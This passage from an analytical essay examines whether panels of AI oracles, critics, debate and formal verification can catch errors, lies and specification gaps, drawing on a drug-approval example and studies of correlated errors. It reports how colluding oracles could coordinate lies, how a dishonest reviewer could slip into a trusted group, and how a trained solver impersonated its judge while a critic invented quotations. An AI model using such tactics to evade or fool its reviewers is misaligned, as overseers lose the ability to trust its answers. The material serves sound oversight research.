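This search doesn't look for J's weaknesses, but an oracle that can predict J's verdicts could choose its answer to win approval. Yampolskiy asks whether a proof could contain an attack on the verifier that reads it. Training can have a similar effect even if the model doesn't plan it, as Wen and colleagues found with a reward function that imitated human judgements.

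A learned judge's objection can also be hard to interpret. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol about some of OpenAI's October results. The model labelled at least one high-profile result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That label might have been right or wrong, and finding out meant doing the audit. The warning could still be useful if it led experts to check the right manuscript first.

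### Proofs about a model of the world

A good enough simulation of the body might reveal harms that the trial doesn't measure. Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal described by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), develops this idea. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the effects will be acceptable according to the model. The proof may be about probabilities, and people can audit it.

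The user of the blood-pressure drug could then write a specification about outcomes, such as that the chance of lasting damage to any organ within ten years must be less than one in a million. If the world model W described how the compound reaches the eye and what it does there, the verifier would reject the compound even if nobody had thought about retinas. The user would no longer have to foresee every way a drug can cause harm.

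However, the proof holds only if W is accurate. Let ε be the limit on the risk according to W, and δ the probability that W understates the danger of this compound. The user can put the overall risk at no more than about ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 2 per cent, the total is about 2 per cent, and proving a smaller ε would hardly change it. The user also still has to decide whether organ damage is the only harm that matters, because a drug that left every organ intact but made patients reckless might pass.

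Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that what they show about the physical world depends on how accurately the symbols describe it. The dangers that worry people most involve biology and human society, which he considers far too complex to model with the necessary precision. Even a perfect model would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody can take those for a human body. Smith made much the same complaint in 1985 when he said that no theory connected models with the world.

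Supporters can reply that W doesn't have to be complete if it allows for the worst wherever biologists don't know how a compound affects some tissue. This makes δ smaller, but if W allows for every harm that nobody has ruled out, the verifier may reject every drug. Yampolskiy quotes a similar warning from a 2016 paper co-written by Sanjit Seshia, later one of Dalrymple's co-authors. Seshia and his colleagues predicted that models that allow for too many possibilities would probably produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless in practice.

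The 2024 paper set out a research agenda, and much of what it describes did not yet exist. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Its planned applications included managing electricity networks, where engineers already have good equations and can compare a model's predictions with measurements every few seconds. If a drug takes three years to harm the eye, researchers would have to wait that long for a measurement showing that W was wrong.

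## What a panel of separate oracles can catch

A user can get a second opinion by putting the same question to another oracle, or by asking it to review the first one's answer. Neither requires a mathematical model of the human body. Armstrong and Bostrom proposed second opinions mainly as a defence against lies.

In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong points out that when the oracles can't communicate, a lie works only if they all happen to tell the same one, because any disagreement would alert the user. If the oracles have different goals and no information about each other's goals, they are unlikely to tell the same lie, so they may have to tell the truth.

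Suppose three oracles each lie half the time, and pick each lie at random from k equally convincing false answers. The chance that all three tell the truth is 1/8, and the chance that they all tell the same lie is 1/8 × 1/k². If k is 100, three matching answers are 10,000 times as likely to be true as false.

The argument is much weaker for a yes-or-no question, which has only one false answer. With k = 1, three matching answers are as likely to be false as true. Armstrong's suggestion of restricting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would therefore undermine his panel. It leaves two answers other than the true one, so a user who saw three matching answers could be only 80 per cent sure of them. Asking for details helps, because liars who would all answer "no" to "Does this compound have other known harms?" may contradict one another when asked "In which tissues does it build up,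 and how much?"

One honest oracle is sometimes enough to catch the others lying. With the random filter described earlier, an oracle might falsely report that no qualifying answer fell into the chosen bin, and other dishonest oracles could easily report the same. A single oracle that produced a qualifying answer from that bin would expose them, because anyone can check that answer.

### When collusion is a losing strategy

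Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a longer list of conditions in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that people can get trustworthy answers from systems they don't trust individually, provided they arrange the systems so that none of them benefits from colluding.

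| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | A design with this effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Several systems propose competing answers |
| Defectors | Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Any one of several critics can expose a misleading answer |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have conflicting objectives |
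| Communication | Any two systems can talk | Few, limited channels | Designers connect only the parts that need it |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and mostly hidden | Fixed models answer each question without remembering the last |
| Knowledge | All know the situation | They share no picture of it | Each system gets only the information its task requires |

Drexler points out that developers already have practical reasons to choose most of these designs. For example, competing proposals tend to improve answers, and fixed models give more stable results.

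A large panel protects the user against collusion only if the user takes a lone objection seriously. Suppose that each member of a conspiracy has a 10 per cent chance of defecting. If a single defector ruins it, a conspiracy of three survives 73 per cent of the time and a conspiracy of twenty only 12 per cent. But if the user goes by majority vote, the larger conspiracy needs only eleven of its twenty members to stay in, and at least that many almost certainly will.

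### The arithmetic of independent reviewers

Reviewers can also catch honest mistakes. If each of n reviewers independently misses a fault with probability q, the chance that all of them miss it is

qⁿ.

Three reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of faults will together miss 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, which is better than one reviewer who misses 5 per cent.

The formula requires the misses to be independent, and keeping reviewers apart doesn't guarantee this. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 10 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 30 per cent overall, but 6.3 per cent of the faults get past all three, more than twice the formula's figure. Reviewers trained on similar data may have even more misses in common.

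Communication can also make the panel worse. If two of the reviewers copy the third's verdict, the panel still misses 30 per cent.

Each reviewer must also be able to recognise the fault in principle. Suppose a sorting program fails only on lists longer than a billion numbers, and no reviewer can run it on such a list or follow the code well enough to predict what it would do. Then each reviewer's chance of missing the fault, q, is 1, and the chance that all n reviewers miss it, qⁿ, is also 1 for a panel of any size.

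The figure of 2.7 per cent also applies only if one objection is enough to stop an answer. If a majority had to object, three such reviewers would let through 21.6 per cent of faults. But when one objection is enough, the panel also stops more good answers. If each reviewer objects to 10 per cent of good answers, the panel will stop 27 per cent of them. The user therefore has to check the objections.

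### The Multi-Box Protocol

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, describes a much more ambitious version of peer review, without human checkers. Several very different superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and can't talk to people or directly to one another. Each tries to modify itself until it is aligned, then submits a written proof that it has succeeded. Monitoring equipment attaches a record of that superintelligence's hardware and software.

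Each of the other systems validates or disproves the proof without seeing the others' verdicts. They also review modification requests and look for hidden messages, and the protocol destroys any system found to have sent one. Systems gain reputation for correct verdicts and lose it for incorrect ones. The protocol releases a system if it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have accepted its proof.

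Negozio uses the "consistent group", the largest set of systems in which every pair agrees often enough, to determine which verdicts are correct. The method is modelled on a professor whose students say that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was.

In the formal version, every item under review has a correct verdict. An honest system i gets it wrong with probability εᵢ, which is less than a half, and honest systems make their mistakes independently. Two honest systems agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

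(1 − εᵢ)(1 − εⱼ) + εᵢεⱼ.

If both are wrong 10 per cent of the time, they agree on 82 per cent of items. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on only 50 per cent. The protocol can then separate the honest systems by setting a threshold between those figures. Let m be the number of items and γ the largest allowed gap between a pair's measured agreement and its expected agreement. The chance of identifying exactly the honest systems is at least

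1 − n(n − 1)e^(−2mγ²).

With ten systems, 200 items, a gap of 0.15 and a threshold of 66 per cent, this is about 98.9 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about dishonest pairs. Two systems that approve everything will always agree, even without communicating. A more careful dishonest system could give honest verdicts on 99 items out of 100 and reverse its verdict on the hundredth. It would agree with an honest system about 81 per cent of the time and easily join the consistent group. The honest members could outvote it on that item only if enough of them judged the item correctly.

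Suppose two students lie about having had a flat tyre and are asked separately which tyre it was. If they guess at random, they will name the same tyre a quarter of the time. But if each has a 70 per cent chance of saying "front right" and a 10 per cent chance of naming each of the others, they will agree 52 per cent of the time. Similar AI systems could coordinate in the same way. An oracle that knows the others are copies of itself can predict their lies by considering what it would say.

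Negozio replies that the systems would differ greatly and could all converge only on the truth, because "aligned" has endlessly many false definitions but only one that matches how people use the word. This is Armstrong's argument with a very large k, and it is weaker when "approve" is the obvious answer for a lying system to give.

Drexler's reply relies more on opposed goals. A critic rewarded for exposing bad answers has a reason to break a silent agreement, even if it can guess what the others will say. That seems the stronger reply, since designers have more control over what they reward than over how differently two systems think. Negozio leaves others to work out how to create enough diversity, and acknowledges that running more boxes raises the risk that at least one system escapes. If each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of ten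 escapes is about 9.6 per cent.

### Agreement about what?

Negozio says the members of the consistent group agree because they are all "reasoning correctly about the same reality". Suppose the protocol worked perfectly and a user asked such a group whether the blood-pressure compound x satisfies S. The relevant reality would be the trial results and the twenty-one limits. Every honest reviewer would answer yes, as a perfect verifier would, because the damage to the retina, though real, doesn't affect whether x satisfies S.

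The protocol gives Negozio's own systems no formal definition of "aligned", because such a definition could contain loopholes. It relies on the word's ordinary meaning instead, so the systems' task is closer to judging against I than against S.

This requires the reviewers to settle what "aligned" means, and Negozio appeals to a conjecture that the opinions of intelligent agents converge on the truth as their intelligence grows without limit. If the word has several valid meanings, a proof need satisfy only one of them, so a system could choose whichever is easiest to meet.

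### Debate before a weaker judge

A vote among oracles doesn't show the user why an answer is wrong. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The models read each other's arguments, so they aren't isolated, but each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. Proponents of debate hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

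Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In many experiments, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in a 2023 study with human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a passage the judges couldn't see. They also tested consultants of different strengths, and according to *Confirmation bias*, judges agreed more often with the stronger ones and became less accurate as a result. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered alone on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could. Some of debate's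 earlier success therefore probably came from debaters quoting the hidden passage.

An oracle's user is somewhere between these cases. They can see the compound's structure, but much of what follows from it is as hidden from them as the passage was from the judges.

Later experiments with people have been fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3 per cent. After a debate, people were right 70.1 per cent of the time, and language models prompted to judge as people with particular backgrounds were right 78.5 per cent.

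In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 507 people. They chose unfamiliar scientific and technical topics and recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns per side of at most 100 words each.

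| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Vote weighted by confidence, after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The large gap between the votes and the single judges overstates the benefit of voting, because Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from a larger pool that included people who later discussed the debate in groups. Individuals in that pool were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate, so counting votes added about one percentage point, or four when confident judges counted for more. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing. All the judges had read a debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a debate beats asking several oracles and taking the most common answer.

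In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Expanding a panel from three AI judges to seven made no significant difference.

Discussion among AI judges sometimes did harm. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, and those in the majority 8.2 per cent. Carro and colleagues had prompted some judges with correct beliefs and others with false ones. Minority judges with correct beliefs abandoned the right answer more often than those with false beliefs adopted it. Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. This somewhat supports Drexler's advice about diversity, though the experiment tested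 conformity rather than collusion.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup closer to peer review. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its answer, a critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. No model was assigned to defend a false answer, which would be an odd way to use an oracle panel. Judges were scored equally on recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

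The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, compared with a consultancy in which the model defended its own answer, and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairings where it helped, judges approved 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. A second consultant didn't close the gap on the coding tasks, so the improvement probably didn't come from the extra computation.

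One task asked for a tree (a branching diagram) in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposed program also accepted totals of 3 and 4. Working alone, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge built a new test case and found the fault.

Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked their claims. In one unsuccessful pairing, a critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for zero and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict.

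Critics can also learn during training to win by misleading the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model deciding whether to accept each answer. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of its answers by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

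Training a critic alongside the solver raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. A model trained with an answer key reached 77.3 per cent. More importantly, the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, but without one it fell as training went on.

The critic was not always honest either. It received a higher reward when the judge rejected an answer, and by the end of training it rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations. Drexler's opposed goals therefore make a critic less likely to go along with a lie, but they can encourage it to invent faults.

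### Errors, lies and mismatches

A panel is well suited to finding errors. If the compound lowers blood pressure by 6 points instead of 10, each reviewer who checks the data has a separate chance of noticing. The formula gives the most optimistic estimate of how often they will all miss it. When a verification tool can check S mechanically, it finds such errors with less effort, so a panel is most useful when checking means reading a long argument or a large body of evidence.

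A panel can also expose lies, including some that a conformance check would miss. Suppose the first oracle's data show damage to the retina, but it reports no other harms. A second oracle with the same data and different motives might mention the damage. The user could then order a longer trial and add the missing condition to S, so exposing the lie would also reveal the mismatch. This works only if the user asks the panel about harms in general, because an honest reviewer asked only whether x satisfies S has no reason to mention the damage.

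A panel can catch much less when none of its oracles is lying. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), three AI systems certified programs against flawed formal specifications in 34, 33 and 24 cases respectively.

Debate has helped reviewers find faulty specifications when they had more than one statement of what the user wanted. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, each with an English description and a set of tests. AI reviewers then compared the debates with the descriptions and tests, and flagged problems in 646 tasks. In 243 cases, the tests were so weak that trivial programs could pass them.

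One task asked for a series of as many random dates as there were days in a given range, including the first and last days. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs produced ten dates, but the tests required nine. The mistake in the tests was visible because the task also had an English description. For the blood-pressure drug, the reviewers have only the twenty-one conditions, with no separate description to check them against.

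## Why oracles that share a specification fail together

A panel of honest oracles will approve the blood-pressure compound if the user asks only whether it satisfies S, because the compound does satisfy S, even though it damages patients' eyes. Adding more reviewers won't help, because they will correctly give the same answer.

The usual ways of improving a panel are to keep the oracles apart, give them opposed goals and choose cleverer ones. These all make correct answers more likely, but they don't help here because none of the oracles has made a mistake. Under the specification they share, the correct answer is to approve the compound.

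A reviewer who happened to know about the retina might object anyway. The objection would help the user, but "no" is the wrong answer to the question the user asked. If the panel reduced reviewers' reputations for wrong verdicts, as in Negozio's protocol, the reviewer would have a reason to keep quiet.

Programmers have a similar problem when they test two programs by giving them the same inputs and comparing the outputs. bshastry, who tests separate implementations of the same protocol this way, points out in *A Green Checkmark Is an Agreed-Upon Guess* (2026) that if the programmers of both misread the same ambiguous sentence in a specification, the test will pass forever. A more careful reader might catch that mistake, but when S itself leaves something out, the programs agree even if everybody read S perfectly.

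### The risk that approval can't remove

Approvals are still useful because they make ordinary faults less likely. Let m be the chance that a proposed solution is a mismatch (in S but not in I). Let e be the chance that any other solution has an ordinary fault and fails S, as a compound would if it lowered blood pressure by only 6 points. Each reviewer independently misses such a fault with probability q. Assume for now that reviewers always approve good solutions.

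If m = 0.05, e = 0.2 and q = 0.3 (invented figures), then 1,000 proposed solutions include 50 mismatches, 190 with ordinary faults and 760 good ones, so 24 per cent are bad before review. One reviewer approves the 760 good solutions, all 50 mismatches and 57 of the 190 faulty ones, so 107 of the 867 approved solutions, or 12.3 per cent, are bad. A panel of three approves only about five of the faulty solutions, but it still approves all 50 mismatches.

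In general, the chance that a solution is bad after n reviewers have approved it is

[m + (1 − m)e qⁿ] / [m + (1 − m)(1 − e + e qⁿ)].

As n grows, qⁿ shrinks towards zero and the risk falls towards

m / [m + (1 − m)(1 − e)],

which is 50 out of 810, or 6.2 per cent. This floor is higher than the original 5 per cent because the reviewers have removed the faulty solutions and left every mismatch in place.

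| Approvals | Actual risk | Risk if all 240 bad solutions had ordinary faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 0.0002% |

A user who overlooks mismatches will calculate the figures in the last column. With one reviewer, the estimated risk is only somewhat too low. After ten approvals, the user estimates the risk at about two in a million, when it is about one in sixteen.

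Better reviewers bring the risk down to the floor sooner, but they can't bring it any lower. A single perfect reviewer, with q = 0, would reduce the risk to 6.2 per cent, and adding more reviewers would change nothing. The floor also stays the same if reviewers sometimes reject good solutions by mistake. Mismatches satisfy S just as good solutions do, so reviewers who wrongly reject 10 per cent of good solutions will presumably reject 10 per cent of mismatches too, which leaves the ratio of mismatches to good solutions unchanged.

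Improving S lowers the floor. If the user halves m to 2.5 per cent, the floor falls to 3.1 per cent. Three reviewers then reduce the risk to 3.7 per cent, which is lower than any number of reviewers could have achieved with the old specification.

The value of m also depends on how the oracle searches. When it reported the cheapest of the thousand compounds, every answer was a mismatch, so m was 1 and an approval gave the user no evidence about whether the drug was safe. Nobody has a good estimate of m for real requests, since the audits of coding benchmarks mostly sampled tasks that models had failed.

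### Jurors with the same evidence

Political theorists have studied a closely related problem in juries. According to the classical result, Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004) that the independence assumption rarely holds in a courtroom, because all the jurors see the same evidence. Their 2002 working paper, an earlier version, gives the example of an innocent person whose hair blows onto the scene of a crime. Each juror may reason well about the hair and still reach the wrong verdict, and consulting more jurors won't help.

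In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. Every body of evidence has an ideal interpretation, which is the verdict the best possible reader would give without knowing what really happened. Each juror has a better-than-even chance of voting for that verdict, and the jurors' errors in reading the evidence are independent. They prove that as the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation. The chance that the majority is right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

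Suppose all the jurors see the same evidence, which is misleading in one case in ten, and each juror interprets it correctly 70 per cent of the time. This table compares that jury with one whose members each have independent evidence and are right 70 per cent of the time.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 66% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.7% |
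| 11 | 92.2% | 83.7% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 90% |

When the evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes the right verdict less likely. A single juror has a 30 per cent chance of reaching it by misreading the evidence, but the chance that a majority of eleven jurors does so is only 7.8 per cent.

For a panel of oracles, the shared evidence would be the trial results. If the user asked the panel whether the compound was safe, the ideal interpretation of those results alone might well be that it was, since every measurement was good. The panel has even less chance of helping if the user asks the usual question, whether x satisfies S. Unlike jurors who convict an innocent person, the oracles could then answer the question correctly and still miss the danger.

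Letting the reviewers talk to one another doesn't remove the limit. Dietrich and List's model can include deliberation by counting everything the jurors say as part of the evidence. Discussion can spread a fact that one juror noticed, such as a smile on the defendant's face, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knew.

The published paper also shows that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt, depending on how much doubt the court will tolerate. Likewise, if the user in the earlier example will act on a solution only if the risk is below 1 per cent, no number of approvals will be enough, because the risk can't fall below 6.2 per cent.

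### Faults that are hard for everyone

The floor formula divides bad solutions into ordinary faults, which reviewers miss independently, and mismatches, which they all miss. Many real faults probably lie in between, because reviewers may share a textbook, a method or a habit of thought that makes some faults hard for all of them to see.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modeled how such failures occur together in N-version programming. Several programmers or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, as spare hardware parts often do.

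Imagine that a very large number of programmers each write a version, and let θ(i) be the proportion of versions that fail on input i. Two versions chosen at random will both fail on that input with probability θ(i)². To get the chance that both fail on a random input, the user has to average θ(i)² over all the inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

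P(both fail) = μ² + σ²,

where μ is the average failure rate and σ² is the variance of θ(i), a measure of how much the failure rate differs between inputs. The usual estimate for independent failures is μ², which is too low unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 2 per cent of inputs are hard, and that half the versions fail on each hard input and none fail on the rest. The average failure rate is 1 per cent, so someone who assumed independence would expect two versions to fail together on 0.01 per cent of inputs. They actually both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, which is 0.5 per cent of all inputs and fifty times the estimate. Once one version has failed, the input must be hard, so the other has a 50 per cent chance of failing too.

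The programmers in this example never communicated, and each version was drawn independently from the same population. Popov and Littlewood (2004) emphasise in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that versions can be independent in this sense without failing independently.

The problem also affects highly reliable versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and on about 99 per cent of inputs no version ever fails. Five versions voting together would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but because the failures are concentrated on a few inputs, it takes seventeen.

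Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of versions fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it 64.8 per cent of the time, and a very large group almost always does. Eckhardt and Lee show that adding versions helps only on inputs where fewer than half of them fail. A specification mismatch is the extreme case. Every version that follows S fails on the affected input when people judge the output by what they wanted, so θ(i) is 1. A machine that checks the same output against S finds no failures, which makes θ(i) 0.

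The model applies to reviewers too, with faults in place of inputs. In the earlier example of easy and hard faults, each reviewer missed 10 per cent of the easy half and 50 per cent of the hard half. The average is 30 per cent and the variance is 0.04, so two reviewers both miss 0.3² + 0.04, or 13 per cent, instead of the 9 per cent expected if they were independent. Risk therefore falls more slowly as reviewers are added, but the floor stays the same, because each new reviewer has some chance of noticing even a hard fault. The floor rises only if every reviewer misses some of the same ordinary faults. If they all missed the same tenth of ordinary faults, it would rise from 6.2 to 8.3 per cent.

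Popov and Littlewood also describe an extension of the model in which the teams must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. If method A fails only on one 2 per cent of inputs, half the time, and method B fails only on a different 2 per cent, also half the time, then two versions, one from each method, will never fail together. Versions that failed independently sometimes would. But a team that changes its language and still works from S will write a program that does what S requires, so the program will have the same omission.

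The way people test the versions can also reduce their diversity. Popov and Littlewood give the example of back-to-back testing, in which programmers run two versions side by side and fix whatever makes them disagree. Each version becomes more reliable, but faults that produce the same wrong output in both go undetected, so the mistakes that remain are more alike.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

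The best-known test of the independence assumption is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine a set of radar echoes, test fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

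The students wrote 27 versions and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a single set could have filtered out faults that several versions shared. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on one million simulated cases and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

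Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07 per cent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases. On two cases, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. One version with this fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

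In the preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved versions from both universities, so bad habits learned from the same teachers don't seem to explain them. Even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs.

Knight and Leveson thought that none of these common faults came from the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier team used it. So people can make the same mistakes even when they start from a good specification. The experiment couldn't have detected a specification mismatch, because the trusted program followed the same requirements as the other 27. If those requirements had described the wrong targets, all 28 programs could have agreed on them without Knight and Leveson recording a failure.

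### The argument over the experiment

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise instead of a rigorous engineering process. They said the program was too small to allow much diversity and the acceptance tests were inadequate. They also pointed to their own study, in which six teams using six programming languages produced very few identical faults.

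In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA papers contained no statistical test of independence. Counting identical faults can't show whether failures are independent, because different faults in different parts of two programs may still make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, compared with six in their own experiment, but it prescribed many of the algorithms and so left the teams less room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics later collected the same kind of data on 20 programs and also found that failures weren't independent.

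The NASA result is the strongest part of the reply, because the programmers used a method closely related to the one the critics preferred. The original experiment did have limits. Students wrote the programs, which were a few hundred lines long. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this problem, and said the result might not extend to others.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics and a former student of Avizienis, objected that a group of versions gives a wrong result only when the majority make similar errors. If their errors differ, the computer can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson counted both cases as failures, which makes sense for software that must produce an answer immediately. The difference matters more to an oracle's user, who can wait when choosing a drug and would find three different wrong answers a useful warning. A mismatch gives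 no such warning, because every reviewer returns the same approval.

Extra versions did make failures much rarer in the experiment. According to the reply, groups of three failed on about 0.004 per cent of cases, compared with 0.07 per cent for an average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been roughly 0.0001 per cent.

It is also hard to show that a particular panel is independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for extremely reliable systems, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to let engineers assume it. For example, critical systems on airliners are supposed to fail no more than about once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule for clean audits, engineers would need three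 billion hours without a failure to confirm that directly with 95 per cent confidence, which is about 340,000 years on one machine.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

N-version programming stayed rare partly because writing five programs costs about five times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again, now that language models can write code cheaply. Several language models are also the easiest panel of reviewers for a user to assemble today, so it matters how often they make the same mistakes.

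In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

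This weakens the argument that liars or careless reviewers will contradict one another because they have k equally convincing false answers to choose from. The Helm questions each have three wrong answers, but models agreed as often as they would if there were fewer than two equally convincing ones. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong answers, models agreed as often as they would if there were between two and three.

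Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. A user who replaces a panel's weakest members with better models may therefore get fewer errors, but the models may share more of the errors that remain.

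Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared error. This would also make accurate models look more alike. But mistakes in the keys seem unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since almost every pair of models on both lists, including the weak ones, agreed more often than they would by chance.

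Correlated errors can make agreement within a small panel considerably less reliable. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, every question has three wrong answers, and errors are independent. When the models agree, they are wrong 2 per cent of the time. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, that error rate rises to 3.6 per cent. If some questions are also hard for both, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions instead of 4, it rises to 9.1 per cent.

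Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. As with the honest systems in Negozio's protocol, two accurate models will often agree even if their mistakes are independent, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

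The similarity measure is 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy implies, and it rises as they make more of the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probability each model gives to every possible answer, so two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

They then had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy accounted for part of this, but the relationship remained for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions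 and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

A judge with the same misconception as the model it reviews will approve the resulting mistake, and may reject a better answer from a model without that misconception. Kim and colleagues found both effects, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves and underrating more accurate ones. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as people rely more on AI reviewers.

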